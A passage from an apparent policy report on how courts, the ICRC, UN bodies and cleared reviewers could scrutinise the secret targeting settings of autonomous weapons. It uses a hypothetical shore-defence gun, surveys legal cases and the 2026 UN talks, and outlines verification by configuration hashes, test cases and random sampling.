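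This procedure lets judges and cleared defence lawyers see secret rules, which neither Turse nor the petitioners in Israel managed to do. (The United States also has a court that routinely reads secret files, but it deals with foreign-intelligence surveillance, not weapons.) However, the procedure depends on a prosecution, and when an autonomous weapon causes harm there may be nobody to prosecute. If a commander lowers the minimum score to 0.85, within the approved range, and the weapon then sinks a fishing boat, the commander has probably broken no rule. A trial is more likely if somebody went outside the range or falsified the log, and the fielded configuration would then be central evidence.

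### Claims after a death in the United States

The American case closest to encoded ROE arose from the death of Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot. On 2 April 2003, a US Patriot missile shot down his fighter over Iraq. His widow sued Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, and alleged that the system was known to mistake friendly aircraft for enemy missiles.

The Secretary of the Army then asserted the state secrets privilege over the software that identifies targets and the battery's rules of engagement. This privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. The head of the department must consider the matter personally, and the judge must be satisfied that there is a reasonable danger of such harm, but judges give the government's opinion the "utmost deference". Once a judge accepts the claim, the evidence stays out, however badly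 a party needs it.

In *White v. Raytheon Company* (Stearns, 2008), the judge read a classified statement from the Secretary in private and dismissed the case a week after receiving it. He accepted that White's widow could make an initial case from public information. But Raytheon maintained that the Army had known about and accepted the system's limits before the war, and that the operators had not followed procedure. The company could not prove any of this without secret information, so the judge concluded that a trial would be unfair to it.

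Raytheon also argued that the United States had set "acceptable failure rates" for identifying targets. If so, the government had approved a figure much like the 1 in 10,000 in the shore-defence example, and the widow of a man killed by such a failure could not find out what that figure was.

Two other lawsuits concerned the USS *Stark*, a frigate that Iraqi missiles hit in 1987, killing 37 of its crew. Families sued the makers of the ship's defences, including the Phalanx gun. In one of the cases, *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corporation*, Winter (1991) saw no point in examining the secret material in private, because anything about the ship's weapons and rules of engagement was privileged and anything else was irrelevant. The court printed the Navy Secretary's list of what was secret, which included Phalanx's reaction time, test results that reveal its effectiveness, and the false-alarm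 rates of the ship's radars. A reviewer would want the same kinds of information to judge a 10-second veto or a minimum score.

The families in the other case tried to make their case without secrets. They gathered 2,500 pages of evidence that they said was all public, including reports to Congress and statements by former employees of the manufacturer. Higginbotham (1992), in *Bareford v. General Dynamics Corporation*, found that this evidence described the gun's general limits but not what it should have done in that attack, and that witnesses might reveal secrets under questioning. Government lawyers had shown the trial judge the Navy's full investigation in private, after giving the families notice only that day, and nobody kept a transcript. The appeal court said it could not review a hearing with no record, but called the error harmless because it had not relied on the secret documents.

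*United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the Supreme Court established the modern privilege, gives reason to be wary of so much deference. The Air Force had refused to give an accident report to the widows of three men killed in a bomber crash, and none of the justices read it. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained no technical details of the secret equipment on board, but a later court refused to reopen the case.

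Claims can also fail for reasons other than secrecy. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the computerised Aegis air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and some of the victims' families sued. Judge Stephen Reinhardt held in 1992 that the case did not raise a political question, but that the United States was immune from claims over combat activities in time of war.

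### Claims after a death in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has been much more willing to examine the rules. It hears claims against states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows them to use lethal force only when it is "absolutely necessary" for purposes such as defending someone from violence.

*McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995) concerned a British operation in Gibraltar on 6 March 1988, in which soldiers shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army whom they believed were about to detonate a car bomb by remote control. None was armed or carrying a detonator, and there was no bomb in the car. The court had the soldiers' rules of engagement and quoted them in its judgment. It found that the rules were close enough to the Convention's standard, and that the soldiers honestly believed what their superiors had told them. It still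 ruled against Britain, by ten votes to nine, because of how the authorities had planned the operation. They had let the suspects into Gibraltar instead of arresting them at the border, and had presented guesses to the soldiers as facts without allowing enough for error.

This reasoning applies well to autonomous weapons. Besides the written rule and the person who fired, the court examined what the planners had built into the operation and whether they had allowed for being wrong. A judge could examine a minimum score in the same way, even if the written rule was lawful and nobody had disobeyed it.

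In *Nachova v. Bulgaria* (2005) the court held that a state must have an adequate legal framework for the use of lethal force, and that Bulgaria's was inadequate. In July 1996 a Bulgarian military police officer shot and killed two unarmed Roma conscripts who had been detained for being absent without leave and had escaped. The unpublished regulations on firearms effectively allowed the military police to shoot a fugitive soldier however minor the offence. The court criticised the secrecy, but objected more strongly that the regulations did not require officers to consider whether the fugitive was dangerous.

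*Nachova* suggests that a state can break the Convention through a badly designed secret rule, as well as through a bad decision to fire. It does not oblige a state to publish every setting, and because it was a police case, a court might well allow more latitude in war.

States that belong to the Convention must also give the court the documents it needs. When Russia refused to hand over a classified decision about the 1940 Katyn massacre, the court ruled in *Janowiec v. Russia* (2013) that the refusal was itself a breach. In *Yesh Din*, by contrast, the missing rules counted in the state's favour. But neither Israel nor the United States belongs to the Convention, and the European court has struggled to decide how far the Convention applies to combat abroad.

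### What a judge could make of a file of settings

If a court did obtain the shore-defence weapon's fielded configuration, a judge with no technical training could compare it with the approved settings and the log of changes, just as an inspector general could. The judge could also rule on whether the person who changed a setting had the authority to do so, whereas an inspector can only report on it.

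Deciding whether 0.85 is lawful is much harder. The judge would need the same test and traffic data as any other overseer, and probably help from a cleared expert whom the navy did not choose. The law of armed conflict also sets no maximum error rate. It requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify their targets, and forbids attacks that they expect to cause excessive civilian harm. A judge could reasonably doubt that a court should pick the number.

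But a judge could review the decision without choosing the score. The court could ask whether the commander knew that the change would put ten times as many civilian boats at risk, what benefit the commander expected, and whether anyone considered a safer option, such as lowering the score only in fog. If the navy had no answers, the judge could send the decision back. Judges already review other official decisions in this way.

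### Whether a ruling can come in time

Most of these cases took years. The table multiplies the length of each case by 20 boats a month, the rate in the shore-defence example at a score of 0.85.

| Case | Time counted | Length | Civilian boats wrongly eligible in that time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Yesh Din* | First petition to dismissal | 39 days | About 26 |
| *White v. Raytheon* | Death to dismissal | 5 years 8 months | About 1,400 |
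| *Turse* | Request to ruling | 5 years 11 months | About 1,400 |
| *McCann* | Deaths to judgment | 7 years 6 months | About 1,800 |
| *Nachova* | Deaths to judgment | 9 years | About 2,200 |

Most of these rulings, like the Bundestag's Kunduz inquiry, would probably have come late, after engineers had changed the software. A late judgment can still compensate a family and change how a government designs its next set of rules, but it can't do much to protect the boats that pass the base in the meantime. A claim brought after a death also starts too late to prevent that death.

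*Yesh Din* was quick because the petitioners challenged the rules while soldiers were still applying them, but the timing was also one of the judges' reasons for holding back. Hayut noted that courts have difficulty establishing facts while events are unfolding. This problem should be smaller for an autonomous weapon, since a judge can read its configuration file at any time and test results may already exist.

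A court can act fastest by issuing an interim order, which applies while the case continues. On 23 April 2018, Adalah and Al Mezan asked for one against live fire. A single judge passed the request to the full panel that day, and the panel rejected it a month later along with the petitions. For the shore-defence weapon, an interim order could make the navy restore the score of 0.95 within days, or at least preserve the logs. But somebody would first have to find out that the score had changed, and the judge would then have to weigh the danger to civilian boats against the chance that a real attacker scores 0.90.

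## What the Red Cross and international bodies can ask for

No international body has a standing right to inspect a weapon's settings. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) can question an armed force about its attacks while the fighting continues, which courts seldom manage to do. It does this in private and cannot compel an answer.

### What the ICRC may see

The Geneva Conventions, the main treaties protecting people in war, assign particular tasks to the ICRC, a private Swiss organisation. Its firmest right is to visit prisoners in wars between states. Article 126 of the Third Geneva Convention lets its delegates choose which prisoner-of-war camps to visit, interview prisoners without witnesses and return as often as they like. A state can refuse visits only temporarily and only for "imperative military necessity". The Fourth Convention gives delegates similar access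 to interned civilians. In a civil war, the ICRC can only offer its services.

No treaty gives the Red Cross comparable access to rules of engagement or a configuration file, but it has long held confidential talks with warring parties about how they fight. After an attack, its delegates talk to survivors and witnesses, then raise their concerns with the commander or the ministry. If the shore-defence weapon sank a fishing boat in wartime, they could interview the crew and ask the navy what had gone wrong. The navy could show them the settings, describe them vaguely or say nothing.

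Armed forces talk to the ICRC partly because it rarely repeats what it hears. Under its published policy, it condemns violations publicly only when they are major and repeated, when its delegates saw them or reliable sources confirm them, when private approaches have failed, and when publicity would help the victims.

Because the ICRC reports its findings confidentially, abuse can continue without the public knowing. In October 2003, ICRC delegates visiting Abu Ghraib, a US-run prison in Iraq, found prisoners naked in dark, empty cells. They broke off the visit and demanded an explanation, and the ICRC gave the US-led coalition a written report in February 2004. By then the US Army had opened a criminal investigation, but only because a soldier had handed over photographs of the abuse. The ICRC had found serious abuse months before the Army's investigators did, but had not managed to end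 it. The public knew little until CBS broadcast some of the photographs in April.

The ICRC does speak publicly about autonomous weapons. In 2021 it recommended banning those that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It recommended restricting the rest, for example to targets that are military by nature and to places without civilians. During the November 2026 talks in Geneva, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, gave a similar message to the UN Security Council on 24 November (ICRC, 2026). The shore-defence system would probably not meet the 2021 recommendations, because it attacks crewed boats of a kind that civilians also use, on busy water.

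### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, contains the main international duty to check a weapon before anyone uses it. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". The state reviews its own weapon, usually through military or defence ministry lawyers, who sometimes work with engineers and doctors.

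A state does not have to publish the review or show it to anyone. Published counts have found only about 20 states with a formal procedure, although more than 170 belong to the Protocol. The true number may be higher, because states need not announce that they have one. At the UN talks in September 2026, Ukraine's delegate pointed out that some non-members have effective reviews while some members have none, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons System* (2026). The United States, a non-member, reviews its weapons under its own policy, and its law requires the Pentagon to report the results of cyber weapons reviews to Congress.

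Reviewers normally judge a weapon by its expected use, which is fairly easy to describe for a rifle. The expected use of the shore-defence system depends on its settings, so readers would learn little from a review that approved "an autonomous gun for harbour defence" about whether it was lawful at a setting of 0.85. A useful review would include the approved range the lawyers considered, the traffic they assumed and the error rate at the most dangerous value in the range. Someone who can't obtain the review can at least ask whether it covers those points.

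Article 36 does not mention later changes to a weapon. Under the ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews, a modified weapon may need a new review, and the UN talks took the same approach. A draft in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) calls on states to review any modification with "a significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. In September the British delegate preferred the word "material", which she said was more familiar in legal reviews.

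Lowering the score to 0.85 puts ten times as many civilian boats at risk, which is a material change in the weapon's effects on any ordinary reading. But the navy could reply that nobody modified the weapon, since a commander only picked another value that the software already allowed. That reply is convincing if the lawyers examined 0.85 in the first review. If they examined only 0.95, the change should need a new review, because nobody has considered whether the weapon is lawful at the lower score.

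It may also be unclear what the lawyers have to review, because a command network that sets the minimum score for many guns is not obviously a weapon. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that the definition agreed at the UN talks could bring parts of such networks under Article 36, and that it is unclear whether states intended this.

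### The UN Human Rights Committee

The most direct international call for openness about targeting comes from the Human Rights Committee, 18 independent experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under paragraph 64 of General Comment 36, the committee's 2018 interpretation of the right to life, states "should, in general, disclose" their criteria for attacks they expect to kill people, including the legal basis for specific attacks, how they identify targets and whether they considered less harmful alternatives.

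For the shore-defence weapon, this would cover the permitted target class and the existence of a minimum score. It probably would not cover the number 0.95, because "in general" allows exceptions and an attacker could use the number.

A general comment does not bind states. The International Court of Justice said in 2010 that it should give "great weight" to the committee's interpretations, so a government that ignores one needs to justify doing so, but no court will automatically enforce the comment. The committee cannot issue binding judgments, as the European Court of Human Rights can.

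In comments on a draft in October 2017, the United States rejected much of the reasoning. It argued that the Covenant protects only people who are both in a state's territory and under its jurisdiction, and that the law of armed conflict governs how states fight. Israel also denies that the Covenant applies outside its territory. If the naval base were on American soil, the argument about territory would not apply, but the argument about armed conflict still would.

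The UN Human Rights Committee can question governments during its periodic reviews of their records. In 2014 it asked the United States to disclose its criteria for drone strikes and its process for identifying targets, subject to operational security. The US government released its main policy guidance on such strikes in 2016, after a lawsuit. The committee can also hear complaints from individuals, but only against states that have accepted this procedure, and the United States, Britain and Israel have not.

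International investigators usually need a government's consent as well. Protocol I created a fact-finding commission that states have hardly ever used. In October 2015, a US aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The charity asked the commission to investigate, and the commission offered its services, but the American and Afghan governments never agreed.

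### The UN talks of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, an expert group chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch adopted a report with elements for a possible "instrument", a term that covers both binding and non-binding agreements.

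The shore-defence weapon falls within the group's definition, which covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In den Bosch said that a weapon is not exempt if a human chooses the class of target but the system picks the targets within that class, according to a United Nations transcript.

The group offered outsiders much less on transparency. The December 2025 draft encouraged states to exchange "relevant practices" on legal reviews voluntarily, bearing in mind national security and commercial secrets. A state could follow that advice by explaining how its lawyers organise their work, without revealing what they concluded about any weapon. The British delegate still saw this exchange as the paragraph's particular value because it could build confidence in the standards that states apply. She has a point, since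 a state with no review procedure could copy a good one, but the exchange would not help anyone find out that a score had changed.

The same draft required states to investigate possible violations through "internal mechanisms". Peru was willing to drop "internal", which might have allowed someone outside the armed forces to take part. In den Bosch then shortened what appears to be the same paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, he said it now contained only the essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

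Several delegations also wanted weapons to be "traceable". The British delegate explained that engineers use the word for the ability to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an AI system's output. An inspector or a judge would need to do this after a weapon sank the wrong boat. The delegate suggested keeping only "explainability" because the two ideas are closely related. But an engineer can explain in general how software scores boats without having kept any record of why it gave one boat a score of 0.96.

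The final bargaining took place in private. The Washington Post reported that US and Russian diplomats led the removal of two requirements, one for "predictable and reliable" operation and one for human review before attacks on targets selected by AI. According to Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, the Post relied on anonymous sources, who said the cameras were off and civil society observers were kept outside. Part of this account is supported by a public statement Austria made a week after the session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria's delegate complained of deleted paragraphs and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had brought at the last minute.

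A few hours before the group adopted the report, its text still said that countries "must" conduct legal reviews. Turkey, which has not joined Protocol I, stated for the record that each state would conduct them only according to its own obligations, and that nothing in the report required anyone to share source code or training data. In den Bosch later summarised the agreed measures on risk as based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, but he did not specify which people.

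The review conference in November was supposed to decide what to do with these elements. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, counts 98 states in support of one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument*, 2026). Early in the week, a majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia objected, and by about 3:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but did not settle its legal status. Løvold wants a treaty and regards the result as a failure. Russia had argued in September that existing law was enough and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

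The outcome does not give outsiders a right to see a legal review, let alone a weapon's settings. Further talks could produce one, since some weapons treaties require disclosure. Members of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines must report every year how many mines they still hold and where the mined areas are, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A group of willing states could write similar duties for autonomous weapons outside the 1980 convention, though the same three countries would probably not join.

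### Showing settings to the ICRC in confidence

A government could give the ICRC access without waiting for a treaty. For example, its navy could invite delegates to the base, show them the fielded configuration and the test results, and listen to their concerns. The delegates would keep what they learned confidential.

The ICRC's record of discretion is the best reason to let its delegates read the weapons' settings. A UN war crimes tribunal ruled in 1999 that a former ICRC employee could not testify about what he had learned in his work, and the International Criminal Court's rules now contain a similar protection. Confidential ICRC reports have occasionally reached the press, including the one on Abu Ghraib, but governments also had copies. Theft is a bigger worry. In January 2022 the ICRC disclosed that hackers had broken into servers holding data on more than 515,000 people, so delegates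 should read the settings at the base and take no copy.

They can also talk to the people in the boats, which most overseers cannot do. A fishing crew might tell them that open boats race for the harbour at 28 knots when a storm is coming, which would put many of those boats in the weapon's target class. The navy may not have tested for that.

Neutrality is harder to manage. A delegate who recommends 0.95 over 0.85 is advising one side on how to attack the other, even if the purpose is to spare civilians. The ICRC already gives views on how armies conduct attacks, but here it would have to advise the enemy too. Each side would then wonder whether the ICRC had used that side's secrets to advise its opponent. If delegates knew that the shore-defence weapon holds fire when it loses its link, they would have to discuss jamming with the other side as if they didn't know this.

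Confidentiality also makes reciprocity difficult. A navy might agree to open its files only if its enemy does too, but the ICRC could not confirm that the enemy had done so without the enemy's consent. Even with consent, the navy would have to trust that the enemy had shown its real configuration. An enemy without autonomous weapons would have nothing comparable to show. The arrangement would therefore work best if a state accepted it for its own reasons, such as finding mistakes, whatever its enemy did.

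The ICRC has lawyers and weapons specialists, including an Arms and Conduct of Hostilities Unit in its Legal Division, but it is not a software testing laboratory, so it would probably have to accept the navy's figure of 1 boat in 10,000. It could hire experts, but people who understand targeting software often come from the armed forces or the companies that make it, which would raise doubts about their neutrality.

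The most serious objection is that the ICRC could seem to approve the settings. A minister could tell parliament that the Red Cross had seen the weapon's rules. Listeners would assume that it had found them acceptable, and the ICRC could not correct them without breaking its promise. This would be particularly awkward with this weapon, since the ICRC opposes autonomous attacks on people at any score. Before the visit, the government would need to agree in writing not to cite the visit as approval, and to let the ICRC reply publicly if an official did.

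Delegates also could not detect later changes from a single visit. If they came every six months and the commander lowered the score the day after they left, about 120 civilian boats would be wrongly eligible for attack before the next visit, compared with 12 at the old score. Prison visits work better because delegates can choose the place, return and speak to prisoners alone. An agreement on weapons should likewise let delegates choose which weapon to inspect, make repeat visits and question its operators without a commander in the room.

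The exact numbers are probably the least useful thing to show the ICRC, because they carry most of the security risk and the ICRC cannot test them. The navy would do better to start by disclosing what kinds of boat the weapon attacks, what it does without a communications link and roughly how many civilian boats it would wrongly treat as targets each year. Delegates could compare that with what fishing crews tell them. If the navy then refused to change a dangerous setting, the ICRC could keep pressing in private but could not force a change, and its own policy would usually prevent it from speaking publicly.

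## How cleared reviewers can examine the settings

In cleared review, people outside the chain of command who hold the needed security clearances examine secret material. With engineers on their staff, these reviewers could measure the navy's error rate themselves, whereas ICRC delegates would probably have to trust the navy's figure. The United States has decades of experience with cleared review, mostly in surveillance and intelligence. In three well-documented cases, the reviewers learned the secret but still depended on what the agency chose to tell or show them.

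### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia who has worked as a lawyer at the National Security Council, calls the combination of secrecy and AI a "double black box". The outer box is the secrecy around national security decisions, and the inner box is the AI system, which even its programmers often cannot explain. A clearance gets a reviewer inside the outer box, where they might find that the shore-defence weapon's minimum score is now 0.85, but it does not show them why the software gave one fishing boat 0.96 and the next one 0.40.

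Deeks argues in Just Security that AI worsens every difficulty of overseeing secret activity. Overseers already struggle to tell whether a secret operation is lawful, whether it works and who is to blame when it goes wrong. With AI, they also have to judge whether the tool complies with the law, how good its recommendations are and who is responsible for an algorithm's mistakes.

The main proposal in Deeks (2023), *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, is a statute modelled on the law for covert action, which requires the president to approve secret operations abroad and tell Congress about them. The president would sign an "AI Determination" before an agency used a high-risk tool, such as one that can start using force autonomously. The president would have to conclude that the use was necessary and lawful and that its benefits outweighed its risks. Congressional committees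 would then hear about the decision, and later about significant failures and changes. If these determinations took too much of the president's time, cabinet-level officials could sign them instead. Deeks also suggests a joint committee of Congress on AI with a permanent staff, and an expert board with access to secrets.

Deeks accepts that a presidential signature does not reveal how an AI system reaches its decisions (the "inner box"). In a Lawfare interview in July 2025, she said Congress could probably address this problem only indirectly. Officials who expect to be asked why a system chose a target have a reason to want systems that give explanations, although those explanations may be fabricated. Congress could also withhold funding until a system became accurate enough.

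Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, welcomes more reporting to Congress. But in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (2025), she asks whether legislators would need the training data, the outputs, case studies or simulations, and whether they or their staff could evaluate any of it. She also points out that the covert action model depends on separate, identifiable actions, while an AI system may run in the background all day. For example, a president could sign one determination for the shore-defence weapon, which would then assess 20,000 civilian boats a month.

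These are good objections to overseeing AI in general, but they are weaker against encoded ROE. Each change to a setting is a distinct action with a date and an officer's name. Reviewers can also measure how often the software is wrong without knowing why. Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed Deeks, objected that people are black boxes too. Software is in one respect easier to examine, because reviewers can show it the same 10,000 boats twice, at two different minimum scores, which they couldn't do with a human guard.

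### A senator without staff

In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a White House briefing on a secret program. The National Security Agency (NSA) was monitoring international calls and emails of people in the United States without warrants. Rockefeller then wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to fully evaluate the program, much less endorse it (CBS News, *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan*). He explained that security restrictions stopped him from consulting staff or counsel, according to a longer extract printed by Media Matters (2006).

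Rockefeller recognised that the program raised serious questions, but he had no means of answering them. His letter had no visible effect. He kept a copy and released it in December 2005, after The New York Times revealed the program. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chair, replied that a senator has significant tools for influencing the executive and that "Feigning helplessness is not one of those tools", as The Washington Times (2005) reported.

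Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have pressed harder in private. But a senator needs colleagues' support for most of what he can do, and Rockefeller could not tell most of his colleagues what was wrong. Justice Department lawyers who had time to study the program were much more effective. In March 2004 they refused to certify part of it as lawful, and President Bush changed it after senior officials threatened to resign.

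A legislator who is told about the 0.85 setting in a closed room, without advisers, would be in the same position as Rockefeller. Any right to see a weapon's settings should therefore include the right to bring at least one engineer and one lawyer.

### What the surveillance court had not been told

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is made up of federal judges who review government requests for surveillance, mostly in secret. From May 2006 it let the NSA collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, showing who had called whom but not what they said. Before using a phone number to search the records, analysts had to be able to state facts that made it reasonable to suspect the number was linked to terrorism. Like a weapon's minimum identification score, this rule set a threshold that had to be met before the system could act.

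The NSA also had an "alert list" of phone numbers, which it compared with the incoming records every day. In August 2006 it told the court that it had put a foreign number on the list only after finding that the number met the standard. It repeated this description in every report for more than two years, but the description was false. On 15 January 2009, 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, about 11%, had approval.

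The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) describes how the mistake lasted so long in its order of 2 March 2009. An NSA lawyer had drafted the description and asked colleagues to check that it was true, but none of them corrected it. The NSA later explained that key people had used the same terms with different meanings, and that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. Some staff had believed that the restriction applied only to "archived" data, an interpretation that the judge said "strains credulity".

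Technical fixes also failed. In April 2008, 31 analysts unknowingly searched the records using 2,373 numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. Engineers then changed the search tool so that analysts had to turn on access deliberately, but one analyst never installed the new version, and two others searched with 280 unchecked numbers despite the change. In a separate surveillance matter, a newly deployed system lacked a software patch, and a filter at one site had not worked since the site opened almost six months earlier.

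The court learned of the problem only when the government reported it in January 2009, and it acted within seven weeks. The judge let the NSA keep collecting records but allowed it to use them only for testing, in cases the court approved one by one, or to avert an imminent threat to life. The NSA also had to review the whole system and swear that it had tested its fixes successfully. The court lifted the main restrictions that September.

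But the judges still depended on the government's descriptions. In October 2011 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court wrote that the NSA's collection of internet communications was "fundamentally different from what the Court had been led to believe". This time the judge had better evidence, a random sample of about 50,000 communications that NSA staff had examined by hand. The sample let the court estimate how many purely domestic messages the agency was collecting. The court ruled that the NSA's privacy procedures for part of the collection were inadequate.

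### Watching strikes at the CIA

From about 2010, staff of the Senate and House intelligence committees drove to CIA headquarters once a month to watch videos of recent drone strikes. They also read intelligence the CIA had used to justify the strikes and sometimes saw intercepted calls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress zooms in on drone killings* (2012). In a 2013 statement published by SCVNews, Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee and had started the reviews, said there had been 35 such meetings.

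A senior staff member said he didn't know that they had ever seen anything inappropriate. Congressional officials believed the reviews had made the CIA more careful, but found it hard to name anything the agency had changed. The staff thought the videos disproved some press reports of deaths. They were less sure of their own judgement, and one admitted that he was "not an imagery analyst" and could check only whether the CIA's description roughly matched what he saw.

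The committee staff who reviewed the strike videos may have missed most of at least one attack. A strike in Pakistan on 4 June 2012 killed Abu Yahya al-Libi, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, and aides said the video showed that he alone died. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported, in an article on the Airwars website, that the missile that killed him was the last in a series that killed between 14 and 18 people, including some who had come to help the wounded. If both accounts are right, the staff saw only the last missile strike. The CIA said it gave the committees accurate information and called any suggestion otherwise baseless. Four organisations that had investigated civilian deaths in Pakistan told the Bureau that the committees had never contacted them.

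In 2015 the New York Times reported, in an article reprinted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, that the staff saw only footage of selected strikes and a sample of the intelligence, not the CIA's internal cables about the strikes. The article appeared in the week President Obama announced that a strike had accidentally killed two hostages, an American and an Italian. The review meetings had won the CIA political support, and some lawmakers used briefings to complain that it was not killing suspects fast enough.

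### From the written rule to test cases

A review of the shore-defence weapon would need to avoid these failures, and it could do so in six steps.

Reviewers should first obtain the settings, the written rule, the approved range, the log of changes and the test results. They need to check how the rule was translated into settings, because programmers can encode even a simple rule in very different ways. In her interview, Deeks described an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues in which 52 programmers encoded a speed limit and applied it to the same real driving data. One group was told to follow the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed specification. The three groups issued very different numbers of tickets. The programmers had to decide, for example, whether three seconds of speeding was an offence and whether two offences within a few miles counted as one. Rules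 of engagement use terms such as "hostile intent", which is much vaguer than a speed limit. Reviewers should match each phrase in the written rule to the setting that encodes it, and look for phrases that no setting covers.

Reviewers should then ask what each change does. For the drop to 0.85, they would ask how many civilian boats were wrongly eligible for attack before and after, and how many real attackers the weapon would have missed. They should also ask how settings work together, such as the veto time and what the weapon does when it loses its link. If nobody at the base or the contractor can answer, that is an important finding, as it was at the NSA.

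The third step is to run test cases on a copy of the weapon's software. Reviewers should write these from the written rule before they look at the settings, so that they don't pick up the engineers' assumptions. An experienced officer and a lawyer can decide the right answer to each. Test cases might include:

- an open fishing boat that races for the harbour at 28 knots ahead of a storm;
- a hostile boat 490 metres from a ferry, and another at 510 metres;
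- an attacker in fog with a score of 0.90;
- a boat that passes every test just as the operator's link fails.

Cases like these can reveal mistakes in the logic, but measuring an error rate takes much more data. Reviewers would need to replay recorded traffic at both scores and have someone independently identify each boat. As a rough rule, if a system makes no mistakes in a number of independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below three divided by that number. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 boats without a mistake, or about six weeks of traffic at this base. It would take longer if the same boats pass repeatedly, because those passes are not independent trials.

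### Checking the weapon itself

The fourth step is to confirm that the configuration file on the deployed weapon matches the one the reviewers examined. Engineers usually do this with a digital fingerprint, or hash. A program reads the whole file and computes a short string of characters, often 64 of them. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one digit, such as 0.95 to 0.85, gives a completely different one. With a sound method, nobody can in practice create a second file with the same fingerprint. A reviewer can therefore compute the fingerprint of the examined file in the office, compute it again at the base from the file on the weapon, and compare the two.

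A fingerprint can leak information. An enemy who knew everything in the file except the minimum score could compute the fingerprint for each of a hundred possible scores and see which one matched. Adding a long, secret random number to the file prevents this.

It also has to cover everything that affects whom the weapon attacks, including the software version, the chart of ferry terminals and any score from a command network. Reviewers should read the file with their own tool, because faulty or rigged software on the weapon could report an old fingerprint.

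A mismatch is not necessarily a breach, since the commander may have changed a setting within the approved range. If so, the log should show a new fingerprint, the time and the officer's name. Settings that match may still not work. The NSA's broken filter was part of an active system, and the people in charge thought it was working. Reviewers should therefore repeat some of their test cases on the fielded weapon, with its gun disabled.

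### How many engagements to read

The fifth step is to sample real engagements and compare each with the written rule. Comparing them only with the settings would miss the main danger, because a weapon can follow its settings exactly and still sink a fishing boat that scored 0.86.

Suppose 1% of engagements break the rule. Each randomly chosen case then has a 99% chance of complying, so the chance that 60 cases all comply is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. Reviewers who read 60 cases would therefore find at least one breach only about 45% of the time, while those who read 300 would find at least one about 95% of the time. In general, if a share *p* of engagements break the rule, the chance of finding at least one breach in *n* random cases is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

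| Random cases read | Chance of finding a breach if 1% break the rule | Chance if 5% break the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 60 | 45% | 95% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Sixty cases are therefore enough to catch a common problem but not a rare one. These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every breach they see. If they recognised only half because they could not interpret the imagery, reviewers examining 300 cases would have about a 78% chance of finding a problem that occurs in 1% of cases.

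Most autonomous weapons will probably fire too rarely for this. If the shore-defence weapon had 40 engagements in a year, reviewers could read them all. But if each one had a 1% chance of breaking the rule, the chance of any breach that year would be only 33%. Even if reviewers found no breaches in the 40 engagements, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 7%. In peacetime there may be no engagements at all.

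The reviewers can learn more from the records of all boats that were eligible for attack, whether or not the weapon fired. In the example, about 36 boats a year are eligible at a minimum score of 0.95 and about 252 at 0.85. Nearly all of those at 0.85 are civilian, so even ten random records would almost certainly show that something was wrong. The log must therefore include attacks that the operator vetoed and those that another setting blocked.

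These calculations fail if the military picks the sample. Suppose there were 1,000 engagements and ten broke the rule. If officials chose 300 of the other 990, reviewers would find no breaches, however carefully they read. Officials might skew the sample without being dishonest, by leaving out engagements with damaged recordings or open investigations, which could easily include the worst ones.

Reviewers should get a numbered list of every engagement, check it against the ammunition the gun has used, and choose the cases to examine at random themselves. For each case they need the whole record, from the first detection of the boat to the search for survivors. They should report missing records as missing rather than replace them with easier cases. Talking to fishing crews would help too, since an attack that appears in local accounts but not on the list is a serious warning sign.

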